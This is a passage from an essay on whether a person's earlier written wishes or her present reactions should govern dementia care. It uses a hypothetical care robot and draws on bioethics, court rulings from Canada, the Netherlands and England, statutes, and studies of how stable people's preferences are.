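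Carl is an unusually helpful example for this argument because he can sum up his outlook in a sentence. A substitute who has only smiles, silences and pushes to interpret must guess much more, and the guesses may reflect the substitute's own wishes. Sergeant admits this difficulty but points out that somebody also has to interpret directives and decide when they apply. That is true, but a written directive at least puts some limit on how it can be interpreted.

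### Well-being and the fear of dementia

Byers finds that Dworkin, Cantor, McMahan and DeGrazia all value something that extends over a lifetime, such as a well-shaped story or a cultivated personality, and give little weight to how a person with dementia feels from day to day. McMahan calls a final period of dementia an "excrescence" on the life before it.

Byers answers this with the philosopher David Velleman's distinction between how well someone is doing at a given time and how well her life goes overall. Velleman holds that neither determines the other. Most people would rather have a life that improves than one that declines, even if the declining life contains more good days, so the overall course of a life must matter. But a good afternoon is also good in its own right, and the overall course does not automatically take priority over it. Byers concludes that nobody should assume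 in advance that Margo's happiness is worth little.

Byers does not claim that present interests must always outweigh earlier wishes. A defender of earlier wishes can agree that Margo's afternoons are good and still hold that she was entitled to give them up, but can no longer treat them as too trivial to weigh. Similarly, a frightening wash is bad for Ruth in itself, however well it fits her life as a fastidious woman, and an hour with the seal is good for her in itself.

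Vulliermet and Kenis think the problem starts earlier, when people write their directives. Films, newspapers and even clinicians present dementia as a monster that leaves nothing of the person behind. People influenced by this picture are deciding about an imagined condition, and many who develop dementia adapt to it better than they expected. The picture also affects how others treat people with dementia. When the activist Helga Rohra, who has dementia, presented her book, an audience member objected that she must be an actor because she spoke too well.

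They also describe Mrs M, an 89-year-old widow whose mild dementia worsened after a fall. A doctor certified that she could no longer express her will. She then improved, and on good days she recognised people and followed simple conversations, but the authorities relied on that one certificate and kept making decisions without consulting her. Her case shows why no single assessment of a person with dementia should be treated as permanent.

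Not every directive rests on a false picture of dementia, though. Hawkins stipulates that Rupina was well informed, knew that some patients are content, and refused treatment anyway because she did not want her life to include a demented phase. An overly cheerful picture can also mislead people. Hawkins thinks that living on is in Rupina's best interests, but says that contentment like hers is not common among Alzheimer's patients, many of whom are often frightened or anxious.

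The objection therefore applies only to some instructions. Ruth's request for daily washing does not obviously depend on a bleak view of dementia, but her ban on the toy seal might. Vulliermet and Kenis list "a return to childhood" among the misleading metaphors for dementia. If Ruth banned the seal because she dreaded becoming a child again, she may have been mistaken about what holding it would mean.

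*Ethics of care challenge to advance directives for dementia patients*, a 2022 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, discusses McMahan's example of an intellectually proud woman who writes an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment, develops dementia, forgets the directive and now wants to live. The article argues that those who would follow her directive make ableist assumptions about people without capacity, by treating a desire as less worthy of respect because the person did not form it competently. It proposes an ethics of care instead, in which respecting someone means caring about the interests she has now. On this view, the woman is still the author of her life story and may give it a different ending.

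The charge is strong against anyone who thinks Margo's life is worth less because her mind is damaged, but weaker against someone who says only that competent adults may decide about their own futures, whatever those futures are worth. Directives are also one of the few ways people who expect to become disabled can control their own care. If doctors follow the directives of unconscious patients but ignore those of patients with dementia, patients with dementia lose a power that unconscious patients keep. The article's best answer is that the proud woman, unlike an unconscious patient, is asking for something else.

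The belief behind Ruth's ban, that a grown woman looks undignified with a toy, may itself be a prejudice about disability. But people are allowed to hold such opinions about how they themselves should live, and carers who disregarded every opinion of Ruth's that they disapproved of would be replacing her values with their own.

### Who is in the room

Present wishes are also easy to steer, while the people helping Ruth this morning had no influence over the sentence she wrote six years ago. This is probably the best practical argument for keeping earlier wishes in view. A person who cannot remember the last conversation and depends on her helper may agree to almost anything if the helper sounds cheerful and keeps moving. A carer with six more people to wash can get a "yes" from Ruth by chatting while he undresses her, or a "no" by being rough. A robot could steer her too, if its designers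 chose the wording that got the most baths done.

The standard account of autonomous choice, by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, requires that other people do not control the decision. Soofi notes that they treat this freedom as a matter of degree, so a steered "yes" may still carry some weight, but it should count for less than one that Ruth gives unprompted. Carers can check for steering by having different people ask her at different times, and in neutral words, to see whether her answer changes. A relative who sat beside her when she wrote down her earlier wishes may have influenced those too.

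### Rules between the two positions

Several writers give weight to both the earlier and the present person. Soofi proposes that carers should consider earlier wishes but not be bound by them. Beauchamp and Childress generally put earlier wishes ahead of best interests but make an exception for Margo. Soofi objects that many nursing home residents with dementia enjoy their days as Margo does, so the exception would leave little of the rule. Following Guy Widdershoven and Ron Berghmans, he treats a directive as a text that carers must interpret, partly by watching how the person responds now. He also wants carers to seek her assent, which means telling her what is happening and involving her as far as she is able, so they should not hide medicine in her food.

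Under Soofi's rule, Ruth's sentence does not by itself justify washing her by force, and nobody may trick her into a wash. Her reactions also help to interpret what she wrote, since grumbling and then holding out her arm fits "even if I complain" better than terror does. It is unclear what the rule requires if she clearly both meant to cover exactly this refusal and still refuses. Soofi concedes that the problem is harder when a person's present decisions are not autonomous to any degree, because earlier wishes are then the only remaining expression of that person's autonomy.

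Andrew Franklin-Hall (2024) takes another middle position in *Remaining True to Ourselves*. His "Revision Model" holds that carers should ordinarily treat a person's current values as authoritative, but that her past attitudes can sometimes affect what is good for her now. *Advance Directives: The Principle of Determining Authenticity* argues that carers should look for the preferences that are authentically the person's own, instead of setting autonomy against beneficence. Neither paper settles the question of the seal, since Ruth's old pride and her new affection could both be authentically hers.

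For people who have lost even the capacity to value, Jaworska suggests a different rule, in which the authority of an earlier wish depends on the stakes. If the earlier person had only a minor interest in the outcome and the present one has a substantial interest, the present interest takes priority. More controversially, she thinks a vital present interest, such as staying alive, can outweigh even a serious earlier one, such as preserving the shape of one's life. She argues that a period of senility can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well.

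For a single wash, this clearly means the carers should stop, because Ruth's earlier self had little at stake on any particular Tuesday, while the terrified woman she is now has a good deal at stake. After a month without washing, the answer is less clear, because Ruth has present interests on both sides. Her skin may be breaking down, and she is still afraid. With the seal, the answer depends on why she banned it. If the ban was a matter of taste, her present pleasure easily outweighs it. If it expressed a deep conviction about dignity, her earlier interest is serious and her present one, though real, is not vital, a combination that Jaworska's two comparisons do not cover.

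One could also give a present "no" to bodily contact more weight than a present "yes". Segawa and Alpinar-Segawa (2025), in *Limits to respect for autonomy principle when caring for people with dementia*, explain why refusals carry more weight in medicine. A patient's autonomous refusal is enough to rule out a procedure, while her request for one also needs the doctor's agreement. But they doubt that this reasoning extends to people with moderate to severe dementia. The German Ethics Council holds that such people can make autonomous decisions about everyday things and express them through their faces and gestures. Suppose a woman with pneumonia turns away from an antibiotic that would return her to her books and music. If her gesture is an autonomous refusal, the doctors must not treat her, and she may die of something easily curable. They conclude that respect for such a person should rest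 on her personality and her non-autonomous decisions rather than on autonomy.

The rule can be defended without claiming that every shove is an autonomous choice. Washing someone who resists takes force, which frightens and can injure her whether or not she understands what she is refusing. Wrongly accepting a "no" also does less harm than wrongly accepting a "yes", since Ruth would miss only one wash, whereas the other mistake may mean handling her in a way she never wanted. A helper in a hurry also has more reason to manufacture agreement than refusal.

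Under this rule, the robot stops when Ruth pushes its arm away. If she nods or holds out her hand, it may start gently and keep checking. The rule does not determine how long she may keep refusing, or what to do when she has soiled herself and will not let anybody near. Her liking for the seal counts as a "yes", and leaving it in her lap does not impose contact on her. Prising it out of her arms would involve contact she resists, so the rule indirectly lets her keep it.

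Carers can often avoid ranking the two wishes by looking for an option that both the earlier and the present Ruth could accept. She might tolerate a warm cloth at eleven, or wash herself while someone sings to her. If she banned the toy seal because she hated people talking down to her, staff can let her keep it and speak to her as an adult. If she could not bear visitors seeing her with it, they can offer her a soft cushion instead before her daughter arrives and see whether she takes it.

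This search should usually come first, because it takes little effort and may resolve the conflict. But it relies on a guess about what the earlier Ruth would have accepted, and it fails if she refuses every kind of wash. After three weeks of refusals, with sores starting to form, carers following a strict rule about bodily contact would still have to stop, while under a rule about stakes the case for washing her would grow stronger. Carers who follow both rules need to decide beforehand how serious the harm must be to outweigh her "no", and who will judge this.

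## What courts and statutes decide

Judges have to resolve the conflicts they hear, because a care home needs to know what to do at the next meal. The case closest to bodily care by a robot is one from British Columbia about spoon-feeding.

### Spoon-feeding as consent: the Bentley case

Margot Bentley was a nurse who had seen patients with advanced Alzheimer's disease and told her family she did not want to end like them. In 1991 she signed a statement before two witnesses, asking others to let her die without "artificial means" or "heroic measures" if she ever had no reasonable expectation of recovering from extreme disability. Her instructions included "no nourishment or liquids". Two decades later she was in the final stage of the disease. She had not spoken since 2010, sat slumped with her eyes closed, and did not seem to recognise anyone.

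In *Bentley v. Maplewood Seniors Care Society*, Newbury (2015) describes how the staff fed Bentley. An attendant rested a spoon or glass on her lower lip. If she opened her mouth, the attendant put the food in and she swallowed it. If she kept her mouth closed, the attendant tried again, then gave up after a couple of attempts. A programmer could write almost the same steps into a care robot.

In 2013 Mrs Bentley's family asked a court to stop the feeding, knowing that she would die within weeks without it. The first judge refused in 2014. British Columbia's statutes presume that every adult can make decisions about her own care, and he found that the family had not rebutted the presumption. Mrs Bentley preferred certain flavours and ate different amounts at different times, and nobody had proved that this was mere reflex. He concluded that she had capacity to accept or refuse food, and that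 she consented by opening her mouth.

The judge added that the family would have lost even if she had lacked capacity. Spoon-feeding was personal care, and an advance directive in the province can cover only health care. Her instruction was also unclear. "No nourishment or liquids" probably meant no feeding tubes, and a second statement, which her husband found in 2011, refused tube feeding but not food by mouth. The judge also found no sign that the legislature meant earlier wishes to justify withholding basic care that keeps someone alive, and said that withdrawing such care would be neglect.

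On appeal, the family argued only that holding a spoon to Mrs Bentley's lips was battery, or contact without consent. Newbury, writing for a unanimous court, replied that nobody could sensibly separate the prompt from the meal, and that the staff stopped whenever Mrs Bentley kept her mouth closed. She added that courts will try to follow what a patient wants in the "here and now", even if the patient once clearly asked in writing for something else. Mrs Bentley died in November 2016, according to the disability group Toujours Vivant-Not Dead Yet's *Bentley Case Summary*.

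The finding of capacity is the weakest part of the case. Her liking for certain flavours shows that she could tell them apart, but it doesn't show that she understood she would die without food. The alternative reasoning doesn't need that finding, but it depends on how one province divides personal care from health care. Under that reasoning, a more clearly written plan would not have helped her, although Newbury advised people making such plans to write clearly and see a lawyer.

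The distinction between offering food and forcing it is more useful to a designer. A feeding robot could present the spoon and never push past closed lips. It would still have to recognise acceptance, and a robot that responds to any open mouth would treat a yawn as consent. In court, the family had to show that Mrs Bentley's behaviour was only a reflex. A designer could reverse that burden and require some evidence that the person can also refuse. There was such evidence in her case, because she kept her mouth shut when the dental hygienist came.

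### The Dutch euthanasia case

In April 2016 a geriatrician in a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. The woman had asked in writing for euthanasia once she herself thought the moment had come, but she could no longer make that judgement. In the home she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When the woman tried to get up during the final injection, her relatives held her while the doctor finished.

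*Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands* counts five bodies that ruled on the case over four years. Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder. They argued that she should have done more to establish that the patient wanted to go through with euthanasia, according to DutchNews' *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020). The district court cleared her in 2019. It thought the document was clear enough and saw no need to check the wish again with a patient whose dementia was so advanced. The prosecution then went to the Supreme Court to clarify the law, not to have her convicted.

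The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal. It held that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from someone who can no longer express her will, if the request specifically covers advanced dementia. Doctors may use other evidence of what the patient meant to interpret the request. The patient must also be suffering unbearably now, with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor should consult two independent physicians instead of one. The court accepted that a doctor may sedate the patient beforehand if the patient might behave irrationally or unpredictably.

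Under this ruling, a patient's present objection does not by itself block her earlier request. Her words or behavior can block it if they show that her condition is not the one she was writing about. Cheerfulness might show that, while a flinch at the needle probably would not. Sedation makes the test harder to apply at the end, because a sedated patient cannot show anything. If a care robot began by calming a person so that she did not resist, its log would contain no refusals, whether or not she objected.

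The earlier wish has less power here than the outcome suggests. A doctor may act on it but does not have to, and only if the patient is suffering now. Margo, the contented patient in Dworkin's example, would not qualify for euthanasia under Dutch law however clearly she had asked for it. Such cases are also rare. Medical Xpress (2020) reported fewer than 20 between legalisation in 2002 and the 2019 trial. A review committee has since applied the ruling to a general practitioner who relied on a patient's directive. Euthanasiecommissie's *Judgment 2020-118* (2020) found that the doctor had acted with due care.

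The Canadian judges gave priority to the person's present behaviour and the Dutch judges to the document, but they were applying different statutes to very different facts. Neither ruling is much evidence about which answer is morally right. The rulings show that both rules can work in practice, and what people have to prove under each.

### Refusals and requests in England and Wales

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 gives an earlier refusal much more force than an earlier request. Under section 24, an adult with capacity can refuse a specified medical treatment in advance. If the refusal is valid and fits the situation, section 26 gives it the same effect as a refusal she makes today. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must also be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if her life is at risk.

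A request never binds in this way. Ruck Keene (2026) explains in *Advance Decisions* that nobody can demand a particular treatment, now or in advance, but a request still counts as evidence of past wishes. Whoever decides in the person's best interests must consider it under section 4(6), which covers her "past and present wishes and feelings", especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and her beliefs and values. Section 4(6) does not rank past wishes above present ones, or present above past, so a robot designer cannot use it to decide whether autonomy counts for or against following a present refusal.

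Ignoring a binding refusal can be costly. Brenda Grant's hospital trust fed her artificially for 22 months against her advance decision, and later paid her family £45,000. But the Act protects carers who make honest mistakes. Someone who treats a patient is not liable unless they are satisfied that a valid refusal applies. Someone who withholds treatment is not liable if they reasonably believe that one applies.

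Under *Mental Capacity Act 2005, Section 25*, an advance refusal fails if the person withdrew it while she had capacity, later gave someone else power over the same decision, or "has done anything else clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision". The official explanatory notes give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness who changes faith. The wording does not settle whether behaviour counts after the person has lost capacity.

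Poole (2021), in *Re PW (Jehovah's Witness)*, had to answer that question by telephone between 11.45 pm and 3.30 am. Mrs W was 80, had Alzheimer's disease and was dangerously anaemic from a bleeding stomach tumour. In 2001 she had refused blood in writing "under any and all circumstances". That afternoon a geriatrician asked her whether she would have a transfusion if it would save her life, and she said she would, if the blood was clean. When he came back half an hour later, she refused. He told her she would die, and she answered, "In that case, I'll die." The geriatrician first thought she had capacity, then changed his mind because her second answers now seemed to him like recited formulas. Earlier that year she had made the hospital remove a do-not-resuscitate order from her notes, and she had never told her children about the 2001 document.

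Poole found that she lacked capacity and that her refusal was no longer valid, and he authorised the transfusion. He read the law to mean that what a person says or does after losing capacity can invalidate an advance refusal, though a court "should not strain" to find an inconsistency, and conduct that is only arguably inconsistent is not enough. Another judge had earlier remarked that a patient's fleeting statements that she would accept medication would not have invalidated her refusal. Ruck Keene sets out the narrower reading, under which only conduct before the loss of capacity counts. That reading would give doctors a clear rule, but they might have to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it.

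The case shows the risk of asking only once. A system that recorded only one of the conversations would have stored a "yes" from the first or a "no" from the second. The doctor also treated the "no" as less genuine because it sounded rehearsed. But people who have held a belief for decades often express it in set phrases, so sounding rehearsed could just as easily be a sign that the conviction has survived.

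The law is less clear about somebody like Margo if she has validly refused antibiotics and now enjoys her days. Enjoying a song is not obviously "clearly inconsistent" with a fixed decision about pneumonia. Her carers might instead rely on a different part of section 25, under which a refusal does not apply if she did not anticipate her present circumstances and would have decided differently if she had. Ruck Keene notes that somebody could make this argument about any change of feeling after capacity is lost, and thinks it comes "perilously close" to paternalism.

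English judges have also been unwilling to let people rule out a later change of mind. A woman with severe anorexia wrote that if her behaviour seemed contrary to her directive, nobody should view this as a change of decision. The judge in her case, *A Local Authority v E*, said he would have found that instruction invalid. Ruck Keene agrees that an advance decision cannot contain a binding order to ignore later behaviour, though a court can strike out the sentence and keep the rest. Ruth's "even if I complain" would also be invalid in an advance refusal. In her request for washing, it binds nobody but is still evidence of how she felt.

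A man with motor neurone disease, whom the court called XB, had refused life support by moving his eyes while others filled in a form from the internet. The form had a box marked "valid until", and a professional had entered a date without discussing it with him. The dispute reached court days before that date, when he could no longer communicate a new decision. The judge found that he had never meant to set a limit. A default expiry date in a value profile could misstate a person's wishes in the same way, and so could a default of no expiry.

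### Basic care that nobody can refuse in advance

The Code of Practice to the Act adds a limit that matters more for care robots than any of these cases. An advance decision cannot refuse what is needed to keep a person comfortable, such as warmth, shelter, keeping the person clean, and the offer of food and water by mouth, though it can refuse a feeding tube. If Ruth had written "never wash me", that would not have bound her carers either.

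In England, whether to wash her therefore always depends on her best interests, whatever she wrote. But force isn't lawful just because a wash would be good for her. Under section 6, using or threatening force to do something a person resists counts as restraint. A carer may restrain her only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and if it is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Three weeks of soiled skin may meet that test, but a single missed wash is very unlikely to.

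*Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, reports that the government has never updated the 2007 Code, although it consulted on a draft in 2022 and announced in October 2025 that it would consult again. Ruck Keene describes the Code as still under review in January 2026. A designer who builds the basic-care rule into a machine should expect to revise that rule.

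Some Americans write directives telling carers to stop offering food and drink by hand once dementia reaches a certain stage, as Norman Cantor proposes. State laws differ on whether such an instruction can be binding. In 2016 an Oregon judge refused to stop a care home from spoon-feeding Nora Harris, who had early-onset Alzheimer's disease. She had refused artificial feeding in her directive, and her husband believed that she would have wanted spoon-feeding stopped as well. In 2019 AMDA, the American association of nursing home doctors, advised its members to keep offering food to residents who accept it, even against a directive.

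Supporters reply that competent adults may lawfully stop eating and drinking, and that people with dementia lose this option unless they can exercise it in advance. This argument is strong when someone turns her head away from the spoon, but no directive is needed in that case. It is weaker if she opens her mouth and seems hungry, because carers would have to deny her something she is asking for. The American palliative care doctor Hope Wechkin and colleagues have proposed a compromise called "minimal comfort feeding", in which carers set no mealtimes and offer food or drink only when the person shows signs of hunger or thirst, and only enough to relieve them. A feeding robot's timetable would therefore be an ethical choice, since offering a spoon three times a day prompts people to eat who might not have asked for food.

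### Statutes that let people bind themselves

A few legislatures allow what the English judges would strike out. Vermont lets a person authorise an agent to consent to care over her later objection. The agent must accept the task in writing, a clinician must confirm that the person appeared to understand the treatment, and an independent person, such as a lawyer, must explain the clause to her. The person must also name the treatments and state that she wants them even if she objects at the time. Vermont defines health care to include help with daily activities in a care facility, so Ruth might be able to make her washing instruction effective there. Her single sentence would not be enough, because it names no agent and nobody explained it to her.

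The Dutch law on compulsory mental health care allows psychiatric patients to describe in advance the signs that should trigger treatment against their will, but a judge must still authorise the treatment. A separate law covers people with dementia and treats care that a person resists as involuntary. Staff may give such care only to prevent serious harm and after looking for alternatives. In the United States, the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 2023, a model for state legislatures, lets people make a mental health directive that they cannot revoke during the kind of psychiatric episode it describes.

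The mental health provisions suit illnesses that come and go. Someone who recovers from a manic episode can say whether the treatment was right and rewrite the directive before the next one. The moral argument for self-binding does not provide this check by itself, and Ruth will not have the chance to review her instruction in this way. Vermont partly makes up for this by requiring a human agent's involvement before force is used under a directive. A robot that acted on the instruction itself would remove that agent from the process.

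### The natural will and the disability convention

German law uses the term "natural will" for what a person wants when she can no longer validly consent or refuse. She can express it by a word, a gesture or a push. An advance directive binds if it fits her present situation. But under section 1832 of the Civil Code, doctors may treat her against her natural will only to prevent serious harm to her health, after a genuine attempt to persuade her, and with a court's approval. The treatment must also be consistent with her directive or with what she would have wanted. Her earlier wish can therefore rule out forced treatment but cannot justify it on its own.

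The Civil Code also requires doctors to carry out such treatment in a hospital. In November 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court held this requirement partly unconstitutional, because moving some patients to a hospital would itself harm them, and gave the legislature until the end of 2026 to change it. Section 1832 covers medical measures, so it does not directly govern washing, but it would be odd if carers needed less reason to force a bath than doctors need to force an injection.

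Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives more weight to the person's own wishes. It recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". The UN committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that states should replace best interests with the best interpretation of a person's will and preferences, and should no longer take away a person's legal capacity for failing a test of mental ability. Canada ratified the convention with a reservation that lets it keep substitute decision-making, and the United States has not ratified it.

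This does little to settle Ruth's case, because her earlier sentence and her present shove express conflicting wishes. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested that "will" means a person's settled convictions and "preferences" means what she wants at the moment, and that her will should usually prevail. That would favour Ruth's earlier wish, but only if it expressed a conviction and she has not since formed a different one.

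### Consent without capacity after June 2026

British law recently moved towards giving people who lack capacity a say based on what they want now. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the UK Supreme Court overruled Cheshire West, a 2014 decision under which people who lacked capacity to agree to their living arrangements could not validly consent to confinement, however happy they were. The seven judges held unanimously that a person may give or withhold "valid consent" through her wishes and feelings if she has a basic awareness of her arrangements, enough to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt about what she feels, nobody should infer consent.

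The ruling is about deprivation of liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights, so it doesn't establish that a person who seems happy has consented to being washed. The Northern Irish code that prompted it also requires more than acquiescence, which is a useful standard for any machine, since a person who has stopped resisting may only have given up. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that intervened called the judgment "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". A person whom the law treats as consenting to confinement loses the independent checks that come with detention. Recognising present contentment can therefore leave someone with less protection, particularly if the people who run the home are the ones reporting that she is happy. The government issued its first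 guidance within two weeks of the ruling. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources* (2026) records that lower courts have begun to apply the ruling and that a parliamentary committee was still questioning ministers in the autumn.

### How the systems compare

| System | Earlier wishes that bind | Earlier wishes that only inform or permit | Effect of a present objection |
|---|---|---|---|
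| British Columbia | Valid directives on health care | Wishes about personal care, such as spoon-feeding | Maplewood's staff stopped when the resident kept her mouth closed |
| Netherlands | Psychiatric self-binding, once a judge authorises it | Euthanasia requests, which permit a doctor to act | May show that a euthanasia request does not fit; makes dementia care involuntary |
| England and Wales | Valid refusals of specified treatment | Requests, and any wish about basic care | Can undo a refusal if clearly inconsistent with it; limits force |
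| Vermont | Valid directives, including self-binding clauses | Informal wishes | An agent can override it if the clause meets the formalities |
| Germany | Directives that fit the present situation | Other known wishes, which guide the representative | Blocks medical treatment unless strict conditions are met and a court approves |

None of these cases is about washing, because families and hospitals go to court when a life is at stake and they cannot agree. The judgments give plenty of guidance on transfusions and feeding but very little on the refusals a care robot would meet every morning. For those refusals, the robot's designers would have to rely on general rules such as section 4(6) and the limits on restraint, which Parliament wrote for people who can look at Ruth's skin and judge how frightened she is.

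In England those rules would let the robot keep offering Ruth a daily wash because her sentence asked for one, but her shove would be a reason to stop. If her skin began to break down, a human carer would have to decide whether the harm justified restraint, and if so, how much. Her ban on the toy seal is not legally binding because it doesn't refuse medical treatment. Her carers would have to consider it alongside her present pleasure in the seal, but they could leave the seal in her lap unless they found a good reason to take it away.

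## Studies of how wishes change and whose wishes people think should count

The instructions Ruth gave six years ago are a poor guide to her care if people who can still decide often change their minds over that length of time. Researchers have measured how often people change their minds, mostly by asking them about medical treatment more than once. Other researchers have described a patient whose past and present wishes conflict and asked the public what the doctors should do. Very little of this work concerns washing or cuddly toys, and most participants still had the capacity to decide.

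### How often people change their minds about treatment

The evidence up to 2014 suggested that most preferences about end-of-life care last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had followed people's wishes over time. Only 24 had enough data to calculate how many preferences stayed the same, and in 17 of those, more than 70% did. Preferences were more stable among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness. They were also more stable among people with more education and people who had already planned their future care. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. The nine studies that checked whether people changed their minds when their health changed showed no consistent pattern.

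Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) found much less stability in a newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. It covers 25 studies, all published since 2014, with 5,711 patients in total. In 10 of the studies, more than half the patients changed a goal or a preference. Murali and colleagues advise clinicians to prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise, and not to rely on wishes written down earlier.

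The difference in patients between the two reviews doesn't explain the gap, since Auriemma and colleagues had found the seriously ill to be the more stable group. The gap comes partly from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and when a study reported several figures they used the highest. On this measure, instability tends to rise the more often researchers ask. Among the 15 studies of good quality, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed, while the length of follow-up made no significant difference. In one study, researchers asked only twice in six years, and fewer than a quarter of patients had changed their goals.

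Some apparent changes would occur even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that 15% of patients at each repeat interview give a different answer from their first one only because they are tired or read the question differently. After one repeat, 15% would appear to have changed their wishes. After six repeats, the most in any study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, 62% would appear to have changed them at least once, if each slip was independent of the others. A fairly modest amount of noise can therefore produce a large headline figure.

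Some changes followed a pattern, so noise can't explain all of them. Cancer patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. People who felt hopeless moved towards wanting a better life instead of a longer one, and in one study patients who misunderstood their prognosis moved towards more aggressive treatment. In a Spanish study, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, 86% of patients kept their preferences, but worsening illness or the death of a relative could shift them. Someone may learn from a bereavement what dying is like, which would make her new preference better informed than her old one. Hopelessness may lift within a month, so a carer who immediately follows a preference formed during it could be responding to a passing mood.

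It is also unclear whether planning ahead makes people's wishes more stable. The 2014 review found that wishes were more stable among people who had planned, but they may have planned because their views were already firm. This explanation is consistent with three randomised trials in the newer review, in which conversations about future care did not significantly affect how often patients changed their minds.

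### People who already have a directive

The strongest evidence for stability comes from the Netherlands. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed 4,463 members of a right-to-die association and 1,263 members of a Christian patients' association for six years, all of whom had a directive at the start. Every 18 months, participants reported in a questionnaire whether they had been through an event such as an illness, a death or the birth of a grandchild, and if so whether it had changed their views about the end of life. In every round, about 97% or 98% said their views were the same or had grown stronger.

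However, the researchers asked these people whether their views had changed, rather than asking for their preferences each time and comparing the answers. Someone whose view has changed may sincerely believe that she always thought as she does now, and Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, note that false memories of one's earlier preferences are surprisingly common. People who join an association to obtain a directive probably also hold firmer views than most. In each round, between 6% and 10% of the right-to-die members who had been through such an event had altered their document or written a new one. Some of them may have only clarified the wording, but this share is several times higher than the 1% to 2% who reported a change of view.

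A change can also go unnoticed. In each 18-month period, roughly three in ten or more of the right-to-die members discussed their directive with nobody, and most never discussed it with their general practitioner during the whole study. If Ruth began to dislike daily washing a year after she wrote her instruction, while she still had capacity, her carers might have no way of knowing.

Broad aims seem to last better than the wish for a longer life. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks, beginning with 82 participants. They rated how important six things were to them, including comfort, independence and living longer. At least 80% of people gave stable ratings for every item except living longer, for which only 33 of the 54 people with complete answers (61%) did. The share of the whole group who rated longer life as important changed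 little, from 43% at the start to 39% at the end, so the group figures alone would not show how many individuals changed their ratings.

But it is easy to be consistent about comfort, which more than four in five of these people rated as important every time. Knowing that someone wants comfort also gives a carer little help. If Ruth wanted to be comfortable at both 70 and 76, a carer still would not know from that whether a wash makes her comfortable or miserable. Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between broad goals and specific preferences.

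### Whom the studies leave out

Robinson and colleagues mapped 52 articles, published between 1994 and 2023, that reported on 40 studies of older people. They aimed to establish what researchers had studied and in whom, so they did not calculate how often preferences changed. More than half the measurements concerned particular treatments. Only two studies set out to recruit people over 80, and four recruited nursing home residents. In the 20 studies that recorded ethnicity, 89% of participants were white, and nearly all the research took place in North America or Europe.

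Most of these studies also require participants to follow a structured interview, remember the options and choose between them, so they tend to exclude people whose dementia would bring a directive into force. This limits what the figures can contribute to the dispute about precedent autonomy, because Dworkin and his critics agree that a person with capacity may replace an old decision with a new one. Stability studies indicate how many directives are already out of date when their authors lose capacity, but they provide hardly any evidence about how wishes change afterwards and none about whether those changes should count.

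One could still conclude that the longer ago someone like Ruth last confirmed her instruction while she had capacity, the less confident her carers can be that it was still her view when she lost capacity. The studies do not support a particular expiry date, because they measured different things over different intervals, and Murali and colleagues found no clear link between elapsed time and change.

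### Washing, meals and other everyday preferences

Research on daily life in care homes is closer to what a robot would do, but it covers periods far shorter than the six years between Ruth's instruction and her shove. Van Haitsma, Abbott and colleagues, in *The consistency of self-reported preferences for everyday living*, compared 37 nursing home residents with 50 university students over a week. That is a good period for estimating noise, since little in a person's life is likely to have changed. Bergmann, Stacke and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a Preference Tool in Different Care Settings in Germany*, went back to their participants after two weeks. *The Change in Nursing Home Residents' Preferences Over Time* covered 255 people in 28 American homes over three months.

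In the German study, preferences about body care stood out as important among nursing home residents, which indicates that washing matters to them. People cared for at home stressed company and eating and drinking. This contrast is only suggestive because the study had 48 participants spread over three settings.

*It Depends* (2016) analysed interviews with 39 nursing home residents who were cognitively able to discuss their preferences, looking for reasons why the importance of a preference might change. Some reasons were personal, such as what a resident could still physically do, and others concerned her surroundings, including who else was involved. A woman might care a great deal about choosing her bath time if a stranger is going to bathe her, and very little if it is her favourite nurse. Her answers would differ from day to day, even though her values had not changed, because the question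 left out who would bathe her.

Residents also adjusted their preferences to what they thought the home would allow, according to the trade publication McKnight's. Suppose Ruth always bathed in the evening and moves to a home that gives baths only before lunch. She may stop asking for an evening bath, and after a year she may say the time doesn't matter. Her preference may really have changed, or she may have given up. A robot that learned her habits from her requests would record the home's schedule as her preference. *It Depends* recommends regularly reassessing both the preference and the circumstances behind it, but this would help Ruth only if somebody also told her that an evening bath was possible.

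A person's recorded wishes can change because someone different supplied the answers. Block and Roberts (2025), in *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion of Nursing Home Resident Care*, examined two preference assessments from 2019 for each of 357,321 American nursing home residents. For 40,799 of them, about 11%, the source of the answers changed. In 46% of those cases, the resident answered first and a relative or staff member answered the second time. In 34%, someone else answered first and the resident answered the second time. Residents' cognition had worsened each time they stopped answering for themselves and improved each time they resumed.

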